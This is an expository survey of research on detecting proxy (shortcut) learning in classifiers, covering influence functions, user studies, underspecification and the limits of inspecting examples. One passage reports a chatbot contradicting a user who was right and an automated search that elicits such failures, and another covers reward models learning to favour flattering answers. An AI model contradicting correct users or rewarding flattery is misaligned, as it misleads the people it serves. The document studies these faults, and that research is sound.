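Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, automated a similar search of audio recordings. They isolated the parts that best explained a classifier's decisions, used audio models to describe them, and had a language model list the recurring themes for a person to review. One theme revealed that a classifier used laughter to predict applause. The researchers had controlled which sounds occurred together in the data, so they could check whether the themes matched a real proxy.

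### Grouping mistakes that share a cause

A single query may be a one-off mistake. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead look for groups of test examples that a model gets wrong for the same reason. They treat two mistakes as having the same cause if the same training examples influenced both in similar ways. The method has three steps:

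1. For each test example, compute a list of 100 numbers that summarises how the whole training set influences it.
2. Sort test examples with similar lists into groups, and keep splitting the groups until some are both large and inaccurate. In the image experiments, this meant at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy.
3. For each of these groups, find the "opponents", the training examples that do most to raise the group's total loss.

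Wang and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to sort X-rays into five age groups. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from the mid-puberty group and left the test X-rays unchanged. In all three versions, the least accurate group that the method found consisted mostly of mid-puberty X-rays. About 80% of that group's top 50 opponents were training X-rays with the added signal.

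These opponents had the same correct label as most of the X-rays they harmed. This suggests the model may have learned something other than the category from them, because examples of a category should normally help a model recognise other examples of it. But the 80% figure can't show that the signal caused the harm, because every mid-puberty training X-ray had it. A person still has to work out what the opponents have in common, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

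The groups also include many examples that don't show the fault. On a benchmark of models with known faults, the researchers checked the ten examples that best represented each group. When the fault was a proxy, 55% of these examples were true cases of it in everyday photographs and 62% in medical images, compared with 45% and 60% for the best earlier method. Someone who inspected ten examples from a group would therefore see about four that weren't cases of the proxy.

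### Proxies that nobody planted

Wang and colleagues also applied their method to a standard network trained on ImageNet, without planting anything. One group contained pictures of wedding gowns that the network had labelled "groom". That group's opponents were pictures labelled "groom" that showed both a groom and a gown, so the network had apparently learned to associate gowns with the label. Another group contained pictures of vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its opponents all contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake.

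These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't retrain the network or edit the pictures to confirm them. To save effort, they also searched for opponents among the test images instead of the training images, so the pictures illustrate a likely cause but don't show that it came from the training data.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a pattern they had not expected. They trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, then read the training examples that most influenced its mistakes. These often had the same sentence structure as the question it got wrong, such as "Is X the same as Y?" When the researchers reworded such test questions as "Is X and Y the same?", which should not change any answers, 10% of the answers changed. Rewording them as "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer but reversed only 23%. The model clearly depended on wording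 in a way that didn't follow the meaning. However, the structure didn't predict either answer, so it isn't a proxy in the strict sense.

Similar problems occur in chatbots. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" It said no, then gave 13 as the correct answer. They attribute such failures to accidental patterns in training data. If the examples that teach a model to correct users tend to share a certain phrasing, the model may learn to correct users who use that phrasing, even if they are right.

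One search for model failures begins with a written description of the failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes prompts with various features, another scores the responses, and the next round favours the features that led to the worst responses. Of the 75 prompts the search selected for this failure, 52% produced it in Haiku 4.5 and 85% in Tülu 3, a model whose developers have released all its training data. A second tool looks for the feature of a prompt that triggers the failure and for matching patterns in the training data. The researchers used it on Tülu 3 and often traced failures to a simple cause, such as a previously unnoticed correlation.

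### Choosing queries to test a suspicion

A developer who suspects a particular proxy can choose queries that should expose it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this for reward models, which learn from human choices to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. People sometimes choose an answer because it is longer or more flattering, and the model can learn to do the same.

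The researchers planted each bias in a separate set of 15,000 comparisons. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one set to favour longer answers and 4.17% in the other to favour flattering answers. The queries were comparisons in which the better answer was short, for the length bias, or free of flattery, for the flattery bias. The researchers flagged training comparisons that raised the loss on these queries. The AUC for detecting flipped labels was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. When the queries came from a different dataset, this influence method had an AUC of 0.62, little better than the other methods.

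The approach also worked on the original data, which had no planted bias. Human reviewers judged that 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence on the short-answer queries were mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Min and colleagues found that as few as 50 queries could be enough, but someone has to choose them with a particular bias in mind.

A pair of queries can isolate a suspected proxy more precisely. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a test that ranks training examples by how much more they influence a correct sentence than an incorrect version of it. The influence of examples that merely resemble both versions should largely cancel out. The test requires a property that specific training examples have and that a filter can pick out. A hospital tag would qualify if the developer knew to filter for it.

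### What the successful cases had in common

In these cases, the model made a visible error, the researchers chose a query that would reveal the proxy, or they suspected a particular proxy from the start.

| Case | Visible error? | Query chosen to bring out the proxy? | Suspect named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | Yes | Yes, a misclassified child | Yes, planted |
| Dogs and fish | No | No | No |
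| Spam labels | Not needed | No separate query | Yes, planted wrong labels |
| Word overlap | In some queries | Yes, pairs with complete overlap | Yes |
| Red square on sheep | Yes | Yes, a sheep without the square | Yes, planted |
| Toxic tweets | Yes | No | Not the specific words |
| Tagged X-rays | Yes | Yes, X-rays without the signal | Yes, planted |
| Gowns and grooms | Yes | No | No |
| "Is X the same as Y?" | Yes | No | No |
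| Chatbot contradictions | Yes | Yes, through an automated search | The failure, but not its trigger |
| Length and flattery | Not needed | Yes | Yes, and planted in the main test |

Only the dog-and-fish comparison met none of the conditions. It showed that the two models worked differently, but not whether Inception had learned what a fish is. In the cases of the gowns and the reworded questions, researchers found a problem they had not suspected, but they started from the model's mistakes.

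Starting with a classifier's mistakes can expose a proxy only if the test data include examples where the proxy and the intended concept disagree, and these can be rare. For Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model, the most useful X-rays to inspect would have been those of NIH patients with pneumonia, which was rare there. A developer who chose ten NIH X-rays at random would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one from a patient with pneumonia.

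## Can people spot a proxy they have not been told about?

In most of the successful cases above, the researchers had planted the proxy or already suspected it. A developer who receives a finished model usually has no particular proxy in mind. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested that situation by building models that relied on a proxy and asking people who didn't know about it to judge the models using influential examples or other explanations.

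### Planting a proxy and confirming that the model uses it

The researchers used three tasks: assigning hand X-rays to one of five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming the breed of a dog. In each task they picked one category and added one of three signals to its training images:

- a small hospital tag with the letters "MGH"
- a distinctive pattern of vertical stripes
- a blur applied to the background.

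In the main experiment on hand X-rays, the chosen category was the pre-puberty group. The signal appeared only on that group's X-rays, so a network could learn to recognise the group from the signal alone.

To find out whether a network had done so, Adebayo and colleagues used the switching test described earlier, whose result they call the spurious score. For a signal *c* planted in category *j*, it is

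score = P(the model outputs *j* after *c* is added | it did not output *j* before)

If adding the tag changes the model's prediction to pre-puberty for 180 of 200 such X-rays, the score is 0.90. The study used only models that scored above 0.85 or below 0.1, so participants only had to distinguish between extremes. A model that relies on a proxy only partly would presumably be harder to judge.

### Comparing the explanations from both kinds of model

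Before involving people, the researchers used three measures to check whether the explanations differed between normal and proxy-reliant models. Each measure compares two sets of explanations.

| Measure | Explanations compared | Meaning of a high similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Proxy-reliant model on inputs with the proxy, and the correct explanation | The method reveals a proxy that the reader knows to look for |
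| Cause for concern | Proxy-reliant and normal models, both on inputs without the proxy | A reader who has only such inputs gets no warning |
| False alarm | Proxy-reliant and normal models, both on inputs with the proxy | The method may cast suspicion on a sound model |

Heatmaps did fairly well on the known-signal measure when the proxy was visible. For hand X-rays, heatmaps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means the two images are identical. For the blur, heatmaps scored 0.21 at best. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by partly highlighting the tag when the model ignored it. Those from normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal tag map.

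The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a category's score responds to a concept the user supplies as a set of example images. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not reliance on the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, TCAV's results for normal and proxy-reliant models were statistically indistinguishable.

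For influential examples, the comparison used the share of top-ranked training images in the query's true category, a criterion from Hanawa and colleagues. On queries without the proxy, the test found no difference between normal and proxy-reliant models. The test for false alarms also found no difference, but this result is harder to interpret. By the paper's definition it suggests a risk of false alarms, yet the paper treats the same outcome for TCAV as a sign that false alarms are rare.

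When the query contained the proxy, more of the top-ranked images also contained it if the model relied on it. A developer would hope to find this pattern, but those images also all belonged to one category. A proxy-reliant model therefore scored better on the same-category criterion, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that the criterion can give "illusory confidence" in such a model. In the boat collection, a water detector given a boat on a lake might return ten boats on lakes, all with the same correct label as the query, which would reassure someone who checks only whether the examples show the right kind of object.

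There are two reasons to show people the examples. First, the same-category share doesn't measure what the images look like, so a person might notice a tag that isn't reflected in this number. Second, to save computation, the researchers calculated the influence scores on a simple linear model trained to imitate the network, rather than on the network itself. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

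### Two hundred people rate the models

The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each rated how likely they were to recommend models that classify dog breeds for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw influential examples, heatmaps, TCAV scores or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

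| Shown to participants | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: proxy-reliant model | Informed: normal model | Informed: proxy-reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Uninformed participants who saw influential examples gave both models a median rating of 3, one point lower than the control group did. The examples made people warier of models in general but did not help them tell which one had the fault. The warning about spurious signals did not change these medians.

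Uninformed participants who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the proxy-reliant model one point lower than the normal one. A one-point gap in the medians may not mean much, since informed participants who saw only predictions rated the proxy-reliant model one point *higher*. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no uninformed group clearly rejected the proxy-reliant models, and that among informed participants only those with TCAV scores did. That group's median of 2 is the only one in the table below the middle of the scale.

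A deployment rating is also an imperfect test of whether someone noticed a proxy, because a participant could see the stripes and still consider the model good enough. The result for influential examples is still discouraging, since these proxies were far stronger than most real ones. According to the paper, the decisive step is choosing the query, which happens before anyone reads the list of training images. To expose a hospital tag, the developer has to choose a query that carries the tag and then notice that the top-ranked training images carry it too.

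### Similar cases can increase trust in a bad model

A newer user study suggests that extra examples can even make people less critical. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less than the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting success for everyone.

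Eighty-three people each reviewed eight candidates along with the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy statistics. A second group saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and the three most similar candidates in the training data. All this information was accurate.

The group with the most information agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 89.3% of cases, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer noticed one in each of the other groups. None of the 83 participants fully worked out the rule, and only three came close to part of it.

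The similar candidates appeared with their true exam results instead of the model's predictions. Only a fraction of the Black men in the data had failed, so the true results helped hide that the model predicted all of them would fail. Lists of influential examples can mislead in the same way if they show each example's label but not the model's prediction.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the similar candidates, because participants saw them together with the charts. The participants were also online workers, not developers inspecting their own model. But the direction of the result agrees with earlier research. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that users find example-based explanations persuasive and, after seeing these explanations, often rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions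 are wrong.

Participants in some recent user studies had an easier task. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 online workers rated written reports on how well they reflected the presence or absence of gender bias in a classifier. Because the workers were asked about gender bias, their ratings couldn't show whether they would have thought of it themselves.

### A classifier that reads influential examples

People may fail to spot a proxy because the examples contain no sign of it, or because they can't see the signs that are there. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. The classifier was given an explanation of a single prediction and had to determine whether the model that made the prediction relied on a proxy.

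The models sorted images by shape. The images came from reduced versions of two public datasets, dSprites (flat white shapes on black) and 3dshapes (three-dimensional objects). The planted proxy was a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image. For each proxy, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on those from the other 30 of each. They used a version of TracIn to find the influential examples.

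The table shows how often the classifier was right. Guessing would give 50%.

| Proxy | Influential examples, dSprites | Influential examples, 3dshapes | Heatmaps, dSprites | Heatmaps, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 88.7% | 67.5% | 79.9% | 100% |
| Stripe | 88.1% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Noise | 79.5% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 98.7% |

Influential examples therefore contain information about the proxy, although how much depends on the dataset. On dSprites, the classifier was still right 86.0% of the time for the square and 82.9% for the stripe when the query didn't carry the proxy and came from an unaffected category. Cardozo and colleagues had not expected such queries to help. When they simulated an ideal method in which only the planted proxy changed the list of examples, accuracy on these queries was 49.6%, no better than guessing. They conclude that the real explanations contain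 traces of the proxy that people often can't perceive.

These results don't contradict the user study, because the classifier, unlike the participants, learned from 140 models whose type the researchers knew. The reported accuracies are also for the same proxy it trained on. To apply the method to a fracture detector, a developer would have to train many detectors, some that rely on a particular proxy and some that don't. She would need to know the proxy to do this, and if she did, she could add it to some X-rays and compute the spurious score directly. A classifier trained to separate two batches of models can also use any consistent difference between them, including differences that someone checking a single model couldn't interpret.

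Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three similarity measures in the earlier study. In their simulations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. This weakens conclusions based on those measures, but it doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 participants.

### What developers ask to see

If people can't use the information in a short list, a different presentation might help. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked potential users what they wanted. They interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health care and self-driving vehicles, none of whom had heard of tracing predictions back to training examples. Then they surveyed 31 people who had developed models.

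Participants in the survey saw a mock debugging tool for two imaginary products, a bird identification app and a credit scoring app. Each product had made a mistake, and participants chose how many training examples the tool displayed, from one to ten. They chose ten in about 64% of answers, and nobody chose one or two. Some may have wanted more than ten, but that was the maximum. Participants said that a group of examples gives a better overview of an error and helps them check their own theory of its cause, though they also wanted the group to stay manageable.

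Some also wanted to group the errors, because one misclassified input may be an instance of a wider problem. This secondary theme came up mainly in additional comments, but it supports methods that look for mistakes with a shared cause, such as the one by Wang, Adebayo and colleagues.

Participants showed no such agreement about how to define influence. In 38% of the answers they wanted to see the effect of removing examples, in 39% the effect of giving them more weight, and in 23% the effect of changing their labels. They usually chose based on what they already believed had gone wrong. For instance, someone who suspected too little variety in the data tended to suggest collecting more. This flexibility helps people test a theory, but they won't test for a proxy they haven't thought of. The study also can't show that people find more proxies with ten examples than with one, because it recorded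 preferences.

### Ten examples that repeat each other

A longer list of examples helps little if they are nearly the same. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied which training examples to display once a method has ranked them. They point out that the top of the ranking often contains near-duplicates and outliers that are influential for many unrelated queries. In one of their examples, the standard top five included several texts with very similar prompts.

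Each selection was scored by how well a weighted average of its examples' gradients could reproduce the query's gradient. For ten examples chosen by an approximate influence function, the squared error was about 190 times the squared size of the query's gradient. For ten random examples, it was 1.8 times. Choosing examples that covered the top 100 more evenly reduced the error, but it stayed far above the error for random examples.

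This doesn't mean that a developer should read random examples instead, because the score depended partly on gradient size. The weights in the average had to add up to 1, so examples with large gradients could produce a large error even if those gradients pointed in a relevant direction. Examples with almost no gradient automatically scored close to 1. The least influential examples scored better than random ones, which reflects the scoring method more than the examples' value to a reader. The finding about repetition is easier to apply, because a developer can see repetition in the list. Schoenegger and Roth did not test whether people understood a model better with the more varied selections.

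### The interpretability illusion

Even a varied list of examples can suggest a pattern that misrepresents the model. To learn what a neuron in a language model responds to, researchers often read the sentences that activate it most. This is much like reading the examples a classifier is most confident about, because the classifier's raw score for "boat" is the activation of a neuron in its output layer.

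*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that a neuron in BERT could appear to encode a single, simple concept while encoding something far more complex.

The same illusion arose for weighted sums of several neurons' activations. Someone may therefore correctly identify a common theme in the top sentences but still be wrong about what the model has encoded.

The paper gives two causes: the geometry of BERT's internal representations and the narrow range of possible English sentences that common text collections cover. If similar sentences lie close together in the representation, the sentences that score highest on almost any mixture of neurons will tend to resemble one another. The same could happen with pictures. The fifty highest-scoring boat pictures from a collection of harbour photographs may share masts, jetties and calm water because the collection is full of them. Comparing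 the top examples from several collections partly guards against this.

The problem has continued since BERT. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features, and *DECODE* (2026) describes reading the texts that activate a feature as the straightforward way to interpret it. A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers automate the process. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines matched trained autoencoders on standard tests, including tests of how interpretable the features were. The paper presents this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on the method.

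### Looking below the top of the list

Another option is to inspect examples the model is less sure about. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts from dSprites. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could identify the shape from its position.

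They ranked images by the network's raw score for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no sign that position mattered. They then took six images with scores near zero. Three were other shapes on the left, where squares usually appeared in training. Others were squares elsewhere. In both cases shape and position gave conflicting evidence, which would explain the middling scores.

Six images are a small sample, but the researchers found the same contrast at other strengths of the link between shape and position. At the 60% level, the link slightly improved accuracy on balanced test images, so checking for a drop in accuracy wouldn't have revealed it either.

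The approach also worked on the celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the proxy was gender. Only about 1% of the training images showed blond men. O'Mahony and colleagues kept the images with middling scores, removed those with doubtful labels, and sorted the rest into three groups according to the network's internal representation. One group had hair between brown and blond, and another had poor lighting or other oddities. The third showed blond people with features such as short hair and a typically masculine jaw, which pointed to the proxy. Grouping all the images, instead of only those with middling scores, revealed no useful pattern because the common combinations hid the rare ones.

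Retraining the network's last layer on a balanced selection from these groups raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender from 47.8% to 85.5%, though overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%. These gains are good evidence that many of the middling images conflicted with the proxy.

These results are weaker evidence that a person would recognise an unknown proxy in such images. Both datasets are standard benchmarks with well-known proxies, and the procedure was to keep increasing the number of groups until a pattern emerged. Someone who doesn't know what to look for may stop too early or settle on the wrong pattern. The middle of the ranking also contains mislabelled and unclear images, so someone inspecting the groups still has to work out why each one is there.

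## Why do clean-looking examples fail to prove that the concept was learned?

Reading longer lists of examples more carefully would help only up to a point, because two classifiers can have the same losses and the same influential training examples for every input a developer looks at and still follow different rules. This can happen even when the models have only two weights.

### Two models that agree on every training example

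Each input is a pair (*c*, *s*), where *c* represents the intended concept, such as whether a picture shows a boat, and *s* represents the proxy, such as whether it shows water. Each is +1 for yes and −1 for no. In the training data, *c*, *s* and the label *y* always match, so the only examples are (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1.

For a logistic regression model, whose score is the weighted sum of the two numbers, the loss is

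ln(1 + *e*^(−*y* × score))

A model with weights (2, 0) uses only the boat, and a model with weights (0, 2) uses only the water. For a boat on a lake, both give a score of 2, a probability of 0.881 for the correct label, and a loss of 0.127. For a street with no boat and no water, both give a score of −2 and again a loss of 0.127.

The gradients also match. In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, the gradient on a training example is −(1 − *p*) · *y* · (*c*, *s*), where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. Multiplying (*c*, *s*) by the label gives (1, 1) for every training example, so every gradient is (−0.119, −0.119) in both models. The Hessian depends only on *p* and the inputs, so it is also the same in both models.

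| | Weights (2, 0), concept only | Weights (0, 2), proxy only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on every training example | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Gradient on every training example | (−0.119, −0.119) | (−0.119, −0.119) |
| Hessian | 0.105 in all four entries | 0.105 in all four entries |
| Loss on a boat without water | 0.127 | 2.127 |

Influence functions use only gradients and the Hessian, so for any query that resembles the training data, the two models produce the same ranking. In this tiny dataset, all the training examples tie. Adding features with the same weights in both models would break the ties identically.

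The training history doesn't distinguish the two models either. The gradient always points along (1, 1), so each training step raises both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A run that starts at (1, −1) passes through (2, 0), and a run that starts at (−1, 1) passes through (0, 2). At every step the two runs have the same loss on every training example, so their summed losses, forgetting counts and TracIn scores for ordinary queries match. Only the starting weights determined which rule each model would follow, and in practice developers set those at random.

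### The query that separates them

The input (1, −1) with label +1 represents a boat on a trailer. The concept model gives it a score of 2 and a loss of 0.127, while the proxy model gives it a score of −2 and a loss of 2.127. A developer can use a single input of this kind to determine which of the two models they have. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses the general problem and formalises the smallest stress test that can distinguish between two candidate models.

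Once the developer has found this error, she might compute influence scores to learn where it came from. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss, but here the loss forms a trough, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every training loss unchanged. The Hessian therefore has no inverse, and the usual remedy is damping.

With damping, the inverse exists, and multiplying it by a training gradient gives another multiple of (1, 1). The gradient on the boat on a trailer is a multiple of (1, −1). Multiplying the matching entries of (1, 1) and (1, −1) and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0, so every training example has zero influence on this query. This is true of both models, even though one gets the query badly wrong. The training data give no information about what to do when boat and water disagree, so no training example is responsible for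 the answer.

The exact zero is special to this linear case, and even adding a constant term to the score removes it. With that term, if both labels are equally common, training examples with the query's label get positive scores and the others get negative ones, but the ranking is still the same for both models. In a neural network, gradients also depend on the internal activations, and the gradient of a lake picture will rarely be exactly perpendicular to that of a trailer picture. A real ranking will therefore always have some example at the top, even if the data contain no information about the conflict.

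### How many examples a developer would have to read

Real datasets often contain a few conflicting examples. In the most extreme setting that Nam and colleagues tested, these examples made up 0.5% of the data. At that rate, 100 randomly drawn examples have about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of including no conflicting example. A developer would need to draw 598 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

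| Share of conflicting examples | Chance that 100 random draws miss them all | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| None | 100% | No number is enough |

These figures are optimistic because a reviewer can see a conflicting example without recognising its significance. A single misclassified boat on a trailer among 598 pictures looks like an ordinary mistake.

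A proxy can also be so rare that the inspected examples don't include it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few training images from one category. One altered image among 60,000 could be enough to make a network associate the pattern with that category significantly more than a network trained without that image. A random sample of 598 images would include the altered one about 1% of the time.

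### When sorting by loss does better

Sorting by loss can find conflicting examples much sooner than random sampling. Suppose 300 of the 60,000 training examples are conflicting. The proxy-only model has a loss of 2.127 on each conflicting example and 0.127 on each of the others, so the conflicting ones take the first 300 places and the developer would see one immediately. The concept-only model has the same loss on every example, so the top of its list is no different from a random sample. If the data contain boats on land, a high-loss list without an excess of them is therefore evidence against reliance on water.

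Wrong labels weaken this advantage but don't remove it. In the proxy-only model, a boat on a lake labelled "no boat" has the same loss as a boat on a trailer, 2.127. If 2% of the 60,000 labels are wrong, about 1,200 mislabelled examples are tied with the 300 conflicting ones at the top of the list. Ten examples picked from that group would still include a conflicting one about 89% of the time, compared with about 5% for ten picked from the whole set.

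Memorisation is a more serious obstacle, as in Kumar's experiment with landbirds and waterbirds, where the final training loss no longer separated the conflicting photographs from the rest. Kumar could still separate them by applying a fixed change to every photograph and checking which predicted categories changed. Rebalancing the training data using those photographs raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for training with the true group labels.

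Sorting by loss can't find conflicting examples if the data contain none. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, by Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, tested this case by removing all the birds on the "wrong" background from the same dataset, then training a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network. The classifier reached 72.7% accuracy on average but only 43.2% on its worst group. GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with high loss, did no better, at 38.9%, because the groups it would have given more weight had been removed.

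The same researchers found that a large failure can stay hidden when the examples lack a particular combination of objects. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network that links images and text, on ImageNet. They then compared the classifier's weights with the representations of words, rather than looking for mistakes, and found that "firemen" lay close to the category "fire truck". To test this link, they generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture in the first set but in only 5.3% of the second, where it labelled 93.4% of the pictures "fire truck" although none contained one. Inspecting the model's errors on ordinary photographs would reveal this failure only if the photographs included a peafowl near firemen.

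### How much a clean inspection is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Suppose that before the inspection a developer thinks it equally likely that the model uses a proxy and that it doesn't. Suppose also that the inspection always looks clean when there is no proxy, and that when there is one, the reader misses it 60% of the time. That is about the miss rate for 100 random draws at 0.5%, even for a reader who recognises every conflict she sees. After a clean inspection, the probability that the model uses no proxy is

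0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 62%

The developer has moved from 50% to about 62%. The table gives the result for other miss rates.

| How often the reader misses a proxy | Probability of no proxy after a clean inspection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

The dataset in the last row has no examples where the concept and the proxy conflict. Inspection therefore looks clean whichever one the model learned, so it doesn't help the developer determine which.

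The calculation overstates the value of a clean inspection because it ignores readers' false alarms. If readers object to 20% of sound models and miss 60% of proxy-reliant ones, a clean inspection leaves the probability that the model is sound at 57%. The user study in the previous section suggests that reading influential examples may be even less informative, because uninformed participants gave the normal and the proxy-reliant model the same median rating.

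Repeated inspections add less evidence when the readers share the same examples. Three clean inspections would raise the probability that the classifier learned the concept to 82% if the readers' misses were independent. But if all three readers inspect the same examples, and the concept and the proxy give the same label in each one, all three will miss the proxy.

Finding a proxy is much stronger evidence than not finding one. If a reader catches 40% of proxies and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models, a report of a proxy raises the probability that the model uses one from 50% to 89%. Inspection could therefore expose the proxies in the successful cases above and still be a poor way to certify that a model is sound.

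### Equally accurate models that differ on new data

The two-weight example is a small case of underspecification (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the best held-out performance requires the proxy. For instance, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and those marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture. If so, a model that ignores the ink would score lower. In an underspecified problem, the intended rule scores as well as any other, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

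D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the early data determine only that difference. A disease with β = 1.25 and *D* = 1 and one with β = 0.35 and *D* = 10 both grow at a rate of 0.25 per day, but about 2% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first and about 36% at the peak of the second. When they fitted such a model to early infections, the starting value of *D* determined which forecast the model produced, just as the starting weights did in the boat example.

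Researchers trained large models repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed. Fifty image classifiers trained on ImageNet had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Two models for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their seed had nearly identical calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched the actual rates of disease) on the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, their calibration clearly differed.

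Text models varied in how much they relied on gender as a proxy. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured whether the models associated occupations with gender. The correlation between these associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models all performed about equally well on the standard test. A model's score on that test was only weakly related to how strongly it used gender.

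In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs was between 83.6% and 84.8%. The models also mostly agreed on individual examples. Of 9,815 pairs, all 100 models got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. For a developer, reading one model's successes and mistakes would therefore have been much like reading another's.

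But the models differed sharply on pairs in which the subject and object swap places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies on shared words wrongly answers that the second sentence follows from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so none of the models had fully learned the intended concept, but some relied on the proxy far more than others.

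Newer models show the same pattern. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The models' final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band. They then taught each model to calculate angles between cities, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On mixed groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. The models that never generalised to mixed groups fitted the unmixed groups as well as the models that did. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as expected by chance.

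Retraining with a few seeds can also make a rule look more inevitable than it is. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a search for accurate models that work as differently as possible. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the search produced three high-performing models whose most important genes did not overlap with those of ten ordinary training runs. Agreement among the ten runs on a set of genes would have shown that the training procedure tends to find those genes, but not that an accurate model needs them.

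### Do learners' preferences fill the gap?

A defender of inspection could reply that the two-weight example is too symmetrical, because real learning procedures are more likely to produce some of the rules that fit the data than others. If networks tend to learn shapes like hulls before backgrounds, that knowledge and a clean inspection together could justify confidence that the classifier learned the intended concept.

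This argument is sound in principle, but the extra confidence comes from knowledge of the learner, not from the examples. In Bayesian terms, that knowledge changes the prior probability that the classifier learned the concept, and inspecting the examples adds no more evidence than before.

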